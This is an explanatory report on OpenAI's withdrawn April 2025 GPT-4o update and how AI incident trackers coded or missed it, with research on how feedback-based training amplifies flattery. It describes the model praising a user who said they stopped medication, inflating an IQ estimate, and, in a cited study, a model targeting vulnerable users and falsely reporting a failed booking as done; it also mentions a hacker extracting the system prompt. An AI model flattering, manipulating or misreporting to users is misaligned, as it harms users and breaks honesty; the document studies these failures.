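# How incident trackers recorded the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

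## The withdrawn update and the trackers that might have recorded it

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT, the chatbot run by the American company OpenAI, each week. Its default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far more than the old one had. Users complained over the weekend, and on Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

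The fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford University, co-wrote a paper that treats sycophancy as a form of misalignment. A misaligned model pursues or favours something other than what its developers or users intend.

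Training had left GPT-4o with a learned disposition, a stable tendency in its behaviour rather than a single faulty output. No machine had broken down and no attacker was involved. The tendency appeared in ordinary conversations, often only as an excessive compliment. Several organisations keep public records of harms in which AI played a part, and they organise those records around events, each with a date, a person affected and a cause. How well a disposition fits such a record depends a good deal on the details of what happened in April.

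### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI changes the model in ChatGPT much more often than it launches a new one. By early May 2025, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involves new post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant by using example answers and then reinforcement learning.

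The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended on Friday 25 April. OpenAI did not announce it in advance because staff expected the change to be fairly subtle, and the company later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. It monitored early usage and user feedback for the next two days. According to OpenAI, it was clear by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as expected.

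By then the complaints were public. VentureBeat (2025) collected posts from X and Reddit in an article of 28 April. They included warnings from Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, and Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on the night of Sunday 27 April that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised fixes within the week.

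Altman traced the problem to more than one update, but OpenAI's later explanation covered only the update of 25 April. The company also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The episode's starting date could therefore be either the day the bad version reached everybody or some earlier day when the model began to drift. The first date is easy to document, but nobody at OpenAI has published the second, if there is one.

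Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's message. Changing it requires no retraining, so the company could soften the behaviour within hours while it prepared to remove the update. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X the next day that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and that his team had found "an antidote".

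The contents of the two prompts are known only at second hand. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions, and Goldman, who covers AI for *Fortune*, printed lines from his comparison. By his account, the earlier prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the later one instructed it to "be direct" and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI quoted neither version in its posts. If Pliny's text is genuine, part of the cause was a couple of sentences that someone at the company had written, and this was the easiest part to fix. It was evidently not the whole cause, since OpenAI later withdrew the model as well.

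The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions. Accounts therefore differ slightly on the date. OpenAI gives 28 April, when the rollback began, whereas *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, a short Georgetown Law brief on the case, puts it four days after 25 April, on 29 April, when the rollback ended.

OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 or 30 April (Goldman, writing on 1 May, placed it on the previous morning). In it, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had produced a model whose answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May it published a longer account of the training changes it thought responsible, including an additional reward signal (a score used in reinforcement learning) that drew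 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI also treated the behaviour more seriously in the second post. In the first, it called the update flattering and agreeable, and said such conversations could be unsettling and "cause distress". About three days later it wrote that the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, and it linked this to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. An editor who read only the first post would have had an irritating chatbot to describe, rather than a safety problem that the developer had admitted.

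### What the model told its users

The most alarming reply in VentureBeat's collection concerns medication. AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI companies, posted a message whose writer claims to have stopped taking medication and left home because their family had "made the radio signals come through the walls". To a doctor, or to most readers, the message suggests someone having a psychotic episode. GPT-4o thanked the writer for their trust, added "good for you" and praised the strength it takes to stand up for oneself. It continued, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

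VentureBeat described the message as an example prompt, meaning that someone wrote it to see how the model would respond. Nothing in the article suggests that a person who was actually ill sent it.

Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, ran a gentler test. In a message full of deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes, he asked the model to estimate his IQ. It replied with a range of 130 to 145, higher than at least about 98 per cent of people, and the comment that comparing him with most people "almost insults the quality of mind" he was developing. The message was the only evidence the model had, and the mistakes in it suggested a lower score.

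A third account, IndieQuickTake, posted screenshots of a longer conversation that ended in what its owner called "an open endorsement for engaging in terrorism". This claim is harder to weigh because VentureBeat printed the accusation without the model's reply, and a user can steer a chatbot a long way over many messages. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* adds that the chatbot had reassured people who told it they had harmed animals, which sounds like more testing, although it is hard to be certain.

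The replies to people who used the chatbot in earnest are less dramatic. Goldman had been asking ChatGPT for comments on ideas for an outline. She noticed that it had begun to call her material "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer", and to praise her "great instincts". She admitted that she had enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. Her account is the best evidence of earnest use because she reported her own conversations under her own name.

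The other earnest cases are secondhand. A Reddit user wrote about a friend who had been asking ChatGPT for help with a troubled relationship. The user thought the chatbot had once been fairly good at this, but said it now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. The user did not say whether they did. The owner of the X account signulll passed on a message from their sister, who had no technical background and said that the chatbot validated everything she wrote and that she was having trouble trusting it.

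The replies that look most dangerous went to testers, who were in no danger, and the replies to people in earnest did damage that is either slight or poorly documented. The tests are therefore poor evidence that the update harmed anyone, but they are good evidence of how the model tended to respond. A model has no reliable way to distinguish a tester's message from a patient's when the words are the same, so one that congratulates the tester will very probably congratulate the patient. OpenAI remarked on 2 May that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", something it had not seen as much a year earlier. With 500 million users a week, some of them will have written in earnest what AISafetyMemes wrote as an experiment.

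Screenshots are also selective, because people post the replies that startle them. A collection of them cannot show how often the model behaved this way, or how much worse it was than the previous version. Shear doubted that the problem was specific to OpenAI. He argued that it inevitably results from shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, in which a company tries a version on some users and watches how they react, and he claimed to see the same thing in Microsoft's Copilot. If he is right, the April update was an unusually visible case of a problem that was also occurring elsewhere, with no rollout date or rollback to mark it.

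### Who keeps the trackers

An incident tracker is a public collection of reported harms or near-harms involving AI systems, kept by editors or by software. Each entry records one event and usually has a number, a date, a description and links to news reports. In many trackers, a person or a program also codes the entries, assigning each one to fixed categories in a classification scheme. A harm category identifies what kind of damage occurred and to whom, and a cause category identifies what brought the event about, such as a human decision, a system failure or misuse.

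AI incident trackers are modeled on transport accident records. Aviation and road-safety authorities in the United States have long recorded accidents so that engineers can avoid repeating them, and the AI Incident Database cites these records as precedents on its site. The comparison is limited because the database's material comes from the press and volunteers, and its maintainers ask readers to treat it as representative of "public incidents" only, not of every incident known within the industry.

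The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, is its executive director, and Daniel Atherton is the lead editor. Anyone may submit a source, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor then either attaches it to an existing entry or opens a new one with a number, a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out this procedure, but it is dated 1 October 2026, well over a year after the update, and describes the editors' current practice.

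The database depends heavily on one person. The site credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, against 156 for all anonymous contributors together and 93 for the next named contributor. Its editors also separate an incident from the response to it, and Atherton and McGregor list suspending a system and updating a model among the responses. On that view, the April rollback could not be an incident. It would belong in an entry about the sycophantic replies and whatever harm they had done, if an editor found enough harm to open one.

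AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private, professional project on the reputational risks of AI. It later became an open repository, independent of government and industry, according to its listing in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Volunteers help to maintain it. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) classifies harms for non-specialists, drawing partly on a large store of documented incidents. Charlie Pownall of AIAAIC was one of its eight authors.

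Members of the public can propose an event to AIAAIC through an online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. The form has questions about what happened, when and where, which system and organisations were involved, what the effects were and which trusted sources covered it. The editors review each submission against the criteria in their user guide. The word "controversies" in AIAAIC's name suggests that a public row in which nobody was hurt could qualify. Outsiders may find it harder to learn how AIAAIC has classified the damage, because the front page of its spreadsheet, in a copy from July 2024, reserved access to impact data for Premium members.

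The third tracker is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris. The OECD's expert group on AI incidents started the monitor and develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Software picks the events, without an editor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service named Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that touch on AI into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated events. Another model writes the title and summary and labels the type of harm.

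The program runs daily on events from one to four days earlier and writes the summary when it adds the entry. The episode unfolded over more than a week, and a summary written on 29 or 30 April could not include what OpenAI disclosed on 2 May. One of the models the OECD uses for the sorting is GPT-4o, but OpenAI's posts concern the version in ChatGPT, and nothing indicates that the sycophantic update ever reached the monitor.

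### The MIT codes on database entries

The AI Incident Database displays codes from a scheme developed by the AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project's researchers extracted 1,725 potential risks from existing lists and classifications of AI risks. To sort these by cause, they adapted an older taxonomy with three fields: entity, intent and timing. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reports that the researchers could code 1,480 of the risks, or 86 per cent, in this way. For another 136, the source document had too little information about who or what caused the risk, whether they did so on purpose, and when.

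The MIT team thus designed the fields for statements about risk in reports and articles. The AI Incident Database applies them to events, but the short definitions it shows beside the codes are still worded for statements about risk. These definitions appear, for example, in *Incident 1106*, an entry about users whose delusions chatbots had allegedly reinforced.

The first field on the page, Entity, takes the value human or AI and is defined as "Which, if any, entity is presented as the main cause of the risk". Because of the word "presented", a coder who follows the definition records what the source names as the main cause, which may differ from what an investigation would find. If the news reports attached to an entry describe only a chatbot's replies, the coder will very likely choose AI. Reports that focus on a company's decision to launch despite doubts could lead the same coder to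 choose human.

Timing has the values pre-deployment and post-deployment, for risks that arise before or after a system goes into use. The definition refers to the stage at which the source presents the risk as occurring, and does not mention when the cause arose. In many accidents this difference does not matter. But when a model picks up a tendency in training and displays it to users after deployment, a coder who follows the definition strictly will go by when users encountered the behaviour.

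The coder marks intent as intentional or unintentional, depending on whether the source presents the risk as an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. The definition does not specify whose goal. In a scam, the goal is clearly the swindler's, and the victim's loss is the expected result. The answer is much less clear when a company trains a model to please its users and the model pleases them too much.

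Besides the cause fields, there is a classification by subject, with seven risk domains: (1) discrimination and toxicity; (2) privacy and security; (3) misinformation; (4) malicious actors and misuse; (5) human-computer interaction; (6) socioeconomic and environmental harms; and (7) AI system safety, failures and limitations. The domains divide into 23 subdomains, numbered by domain, so 5.1 is the first subdomain of human-computer interaction. An ordinary case is easy to classify. When criminals use a cloned voice to trick a family out of its savings, the entity is human, the intent is intentional, the timing is post-deployment and the domain is malicious actors and misuse.

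Three of the subdomains could plausibly apply to a chatbot that flatters its users. Subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", belongs to the domain on human-computer interaction. It suits cases in which users come to harm because they trust the system too much or use it for something it cannot safely do. A person who stops taking medication because a chatbot approved would fit there, as would a milder case, the "emotional over-reliance" that OpenAI mentioned on 2 May.

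Subdomains 7.1 and 7.3 both belong to the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, and both cover problems in the system itself. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals or values, so misalignment fits there. Subdomain 7.3 covers lack of capability or robustness. It fits a system that is not good enough at its task or that fails when conditions change, such as a self-driving car whose software does not recognise a pedestrian in the dark. The choice between them depends on what one thinks went wrong. If a model praises a bad plan because it cannot tell good plans from bad ones, it lacks a capability, and 7.3 fits better. If it can tell the difference but praises the plan anyway because training rewarded praise, it is not behaving as its developers wanted, and 7.1 fits better.

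These choices also affect the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the same taxonomies, along with severity ratings, to entries from the AI Incident Database. The tracker directs anyone with a new report to submit it to the database, and its charts, such as the one showing the share of incidents associated with each developer, can only include events already entered there. Editors do not necessarily choose the codes. The AI Incident Database labels those on *Incident 1106* "Machine-Classified" and displays a single subdomain, so that field cannot show both harm through a user's trust and a fault in the model's training.

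## OpenAI's explanation: reward signals from user feedback

A coder choosing between the MIT codes for a flattering chatbot has to decide what went wrong in its training. Nearly all the public evidence on that comes from OpenAI. In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI described how it trains an update, which changes it suspected, and why its checks did not stop the GPT-4o update.

### Several scores, each with a weight

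OpenAI starts post-training with supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring each of the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusting the model to give high-scoring kinds of answers more often and low-scoring kinds less often.

The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight. The Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but a high enough score for pleasing the user can outweigh the score for following the Model Spec.

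OpenAI often tests small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that. For the 25 April update, the candidate changes included better use of user feedback, better use of memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

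OpenAI hedged nearly every part of this explanation, which it called an "early assessment". It said that each change had looked beneficial by itself but "may have played a part" once combined with the others, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The company had seen some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not disclose what the primary signal measured, how much influence that signal had lost, or how much of the loss was due to the thumbs data.

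### A worked example with invented numbers

OpenAI published no weights or scores, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. An answer's total reward is the weighted sum of its two scores.

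| Weight of primary signal / user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the top row, the candid answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, against 0.58 for the flattering one. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher. If *w* is the weight of the primary signal, the candid answer earns 0.4 + 0.4*w* and the flattering one 0.9 − 0.4*w*. The two are equal at *w* = 0.625, and below that point training favours flattery. The primary signal scores the candid answer higher by the same margin in every row, but it has less weight in the lower rows.

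The two middle rows show how changes that pass their tests separately can cause a failure when combined. Suppose the primary signal starts with a weight of 0.8 and two changes each reduce it by 0.1. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins, 0.68 to 0.62, so testing them one at a time would reveal no problem. With both, the flattering answer wins, 0.66 to 0.64. OpenAI's account follows this pattern, although its changes may not all have worked through the weights, and a real system has many more than two signals.

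### The shorter account that came first

In the earlier post, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how a person's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to change how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, and to give users more control over the chatbot's personality. The post does not cover a primary signal, memory, missing tests or the decision to launch.

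The two posts also describe the thumbs data differently. In the first, OpenAI said it ordinarily uses this data to teach its models and had given it too much weight. In the second, it said the update had introduced the data as an additional signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it did not explain the difference. The programmer Simon Willison called the first post "relatively thin" and likened the second to a good postmortem on a service outage. He was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

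The cause an editor records depends on which OpenAI post they use. From the first, they would write that the company listened too much to quick reactions, and from the second, that a combination of training changes weakened a safeguard. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, gave an explanation between these two on Reddit. According to Georgetown Law, she said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback.

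### Why the checks did not stop it

In the second half of its 2 May post, OpenAI described its review process more definitely than it had described training. Before a launch, staff run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers also spend time talking to the new model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but OpenAI wrote that these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, a small number of users try the model in an A/B test.

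A model that flatters an ordinary, well-meaning user could pass all of these checks. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the launch process. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested users liked the new model. Some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy.

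OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when A/B tests look good, and to consider an opt-in trial phase.

The favourable A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The update had added a reward for earning a thumbs-up, so if the training worked, the model would do well in a test that counts thumbs-up whether or not its answers had improved. Only the designers judged the model by a standard other than their own pleasure in using it.

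In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed that the company should have had a sycophancy test, but asked what it would have shown. Someone must still decide how bad a score has to be to stop a launch. The April decision suggests that users' enthusiasm might have outweighed a middling score, as it outweighed the testers' impressions.

Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in the year before the update, and that the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. These facts make the missing test less surprising, but nobody has shown that the cuts caused the omission.

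### What employees told the *Times*

The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, which The New York Times published in November 2025. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and some anonymously. The article reports that the withdrawn update was called HH internally. HH was one of many candidate versions, and a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety went to A/B tests. Users preferred HH's answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it each day. By then, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT.

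In its first post, OpenAI had proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, but users also returned more often to HH. Measuring satisfaction over days instead of seconds might not have caught the problem, because people can keep coming back for flattery.

The testers' doubts were also more specific than "slightly off" suggests. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that the team had said HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these accounts are right, some testers had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch, although OpenAI's post gave the impression that they had noticed something about tone without naming it.

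Employees largely supported OpenAI's account of the cause. Teams that examined what went into HH concluded that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Four employees described another factor, which neither post mentions. OpenAI had relied on an automated tool that analysed conversations to judge whether people had liked them, and it sometimes marked a conversation as happy when the chatbot had expressed emotional closeness. It is unclear from the article whether the tool's results were used in training or only to evaluate candidates.

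The New York Times reported that the version OpenAI restored, called GG and dating from late March, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates also suggests that the sycophancy predated HH, as do emails that he and other leaders received in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. The thumbs signal introduced with HH can explain why the flattery became so much worse in late April, but not why GG was already sycophantic, and OpenAI has offered no separate cause for that.

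Shorter accounts left out much of this uncertainty. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* states that the memory feature "made the effect even stronger", but omits OpenAI's caveat that it had seen this only in some cases. *M-CARE* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting faults in model behaviour as clinical cases, includes the rollback as case 16. It attributes the problem without qualification to a miscalibrated feedback loop in training, and classes the model before the update as not pathologically sycophantic. The case report relies on OpenAI's public statements, and the *Times* account contradicts its description of the earlier model. Trackers that work from press summaries can easily repeat these errors.

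### Research on feedback and flattery

OpenAI's explanation relies on user feedback generally pushing models towards agreement, which researchers had suspected for years. The AI company Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues there reported that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

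The closest forerunner appeared five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small open model that already had safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and falsely reported that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and target them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

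Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found these models no worse than before the training. Averaging results over many users, as A/B tests do, would also have hidden the problem. The experiment used simulated users designed to be gameable and a model far smaller than GPT-4o, so it shows what this kind of training can do but doesn't establish what happened in April 2025. HH flattered almost everybody, which is partly why people noticed it within a day.

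Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism mathematically. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model that predicts them, and then they train the chatbot to earn a high reward. In an idealised version of the second stage, the trained model gives an answer with probability proportional to

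*p* × e^(β*r*)

where *p* is the probability of the answer before this training, *r* is its reward, and β is the strength of the push towards high rewards. Flattery increases if flattering answers tend to carry more of the weight e^(β*r*) than candid ones.

Using the table's invented numbers, suppose the model flatters half the time at first and β is 10. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower than the candid one, and the model ends up flattering about 20 per cent of the time. With equal weights, it scores 0.10 higher, and the share rises to about 73 per cent. If the model had flattered only 1 per cent of the time at the start, equal weights would raise the share to less than 3 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that training has the most effect when the model was about equally likely to give either answer beforehand. If the *Times* is right that GG was already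 sycophantic, the new signal in HH had a substantial existing tendency to amplify.

In the paper's model, the extra reward for agreement can come only from people's choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The reward model scores agreement higher if the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs, is positive, provided that it can represent people's preferences accurately. A majority for agreement is not enough, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement.

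To see how often this happens, the researchers used factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and correction on the rest. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others. Feedback can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the question.

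Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people then reward agreement with their own mistakes. In ChatGPT, a thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) offer some support for this, but also the best reason to doubt the simple explanation. They examined three large collections of human preferences and found that people chose the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In one collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, and equally agreeable in the rest. In another, it was more agreeable in 15.8 per cent and less agreeable in 14.3 per cent. The preference for agreement was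 often strongest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

There were exceptions when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own prompts, the agreeable answer led by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which used paid annotators in five countries, it trailed by 2.3 points. This roughly fits the conjecture, although the collections differ in many other ways, and the lead was only 3.4 points in a third collection, where crowdworkers played the user. Questions about a quarrel with a partner or a grievance against one's family are also much closer than maths problems to what troubled OpenAI.

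Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested automated judges, which are language models that score answers against written criteria. For 20 well-meaning values, such as supportiveness and empathy, they had a model write the criteria, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. A small model trained on criteria that stressed the values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.88 per cent of test cases, against 36.93 per cent when the criteria stressed the opposite, a gap of 2.95 points that had grown throughout training. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they looked likely to favour sycophancy, and values picked at random moved the model in both directions. The result is modest, but it makes the automated conversation tool that employees described to the *Times* a plausible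 contributor, since software that checks whether users are happy can also reward agreement.

OpenAI's cautious remark about memory holds up fairly well. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded two weeks of conversations between 38 people and a chatbot, then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history. A summary of the user, like those a memory feature stores, increased overly agreeable answers by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found increases in all 14 models they tested when a profile of the user came directly before the question. The average increase was 6.97 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. The effect of memory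 evidently varies a lot between models, and no outsider has measured it in HH.

### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025 with the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default, described the rollback but added nothing about its cause. It did report that staff had changed their method. They now scored answers for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real ones, and used the score as a reward signal that explicitly counted against flattery.

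On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. These are large improvements, but they do not show how bad the April update was, because the comparison is with "the most recent GPT-4o model" and OpenAI has published no score for HH or for the version it restored. The percentages are also relative, so they do not show how often the older model flattered people.

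*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the reduction in sycophancy but raised the concern that a model trained against a score would eventually learn to flatter in ways that people do not notice. Training on user feedback had already shown that a model can score well without serving the user.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, responses to people in distress fell short of the company's standards 65 to 80 per cent less often. OpenAI also introduced an evaluation set for emotional reliance, a topic that in May it had described as still in research and not yet part of the launch process.

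OpenAI could have published much more about the update, as its account of a later and far less serious problem shows. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced this to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. An audit of training data found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to answers to the same problems that did not. Staff also tracked the habit during training and found that it spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, where nobody had rewarded it.

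For sycophancy, OpenAI published no comparable audit of the thumbs signal, no scores for flattering and candid answers, and no results from versions trained with one change left out. It may have done such work privately, since the *Times* reported that teams had examined the ingredients of HH, but outsiders have only its conclusion. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone to verify them. The mechanism is credible because independent research supports each step, but OpenAI's account of how much each change contributed in April 2025 is still an early guess.

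### Six facts for a full record

An entry that did justice to the event would contain the following facts, with the uncertainty attached to each.

1. The behaviour: the withdrawn version of GPT-4o flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulses more than its predecessor did. The comparison belongs in the entry because the predecessor was apparently sycophantic too.
2. The harm: OpenAI named risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but identified no injured person. An entry should distinguish these admitted risks from damage to particular users, and should not assume that a harmed user was talking to this version.
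3. The reward change: OpenAI added a signal from users' ratings and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary signal. The source is the developer's early assessment, which the *Times* partly corroborated through employees.
4. The missing test: OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its own Model Spec prohibited the behaviour.
5. The launch decision: people at OpenAI released the update after testers had expressed doubts, because users in the A/B tests liked it. Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* named whoever gave the final approval.
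6. Detection and withdrawal: public complaints exposed the behaviour over a weekend, and OpenAI changed the system prompt and then restored the March version. An entry that gives the rollback as the end of the problem would be wrong if the *Times* account of that version is right.

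## Whether the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC have an entry for the withdrawal

Neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC's repository appears to have an entry for the withdrawn update. For the AI Incident Database, this is based on a full list of the entries opened in spring 2025 and on the database's pages for OpenAI and its products. The evidence for AIAAIC is much more limited.

### The search in the AI Incident Database

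Atherton (2025), in the AI Incident Database's newsletter, *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the entries that the editors added in April and May 2025, numbered 1008 to 1090. None of the 83 is about the GPT-4o update. Three titles name an OpenAI product, and these entries concern fake receipts and prescriptions made with GPT-4o, an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 by OpenAI's Operator agent, and a user's complaint that ChatGPT had allowed a suicide letter without any crisis intervention. The complaint is dated 19 April, six days before OpenAI finished rolling out the update.

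The editors did cover that week, with six entries dated between 24 and 29 April. These include one on an unauthorised AI study on Reddit, which moderators attributed to University of Zurich researchers, and one on a phone scam in Louisville, Kentucky.

The roundup does not show whether the database has an entry on the GPT-4o update, because editors number events when they process them rather than when they happen. Of the 83 entries, 38 have dates before April 2025, including 18 from before 2025, and the oldest is from August 2017. An entry on the update could therefore have appeared months later under a much higher number.

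The AI Incident Database keeps pages for companies, products and affected groups, which make later entries easier to find. Each page shows up to four entries in full for each role, such as developer or harmed party, and lists others by number and title under related names. A late 2026 copy of the *GPT-4o* page lists 11 entries, none of them about the update. Eight concern people whom the chatbot's replies allegedly harmed. The other three are about spam in the model's Chinese training data, Russian disinformation and a cloned brokerage website.

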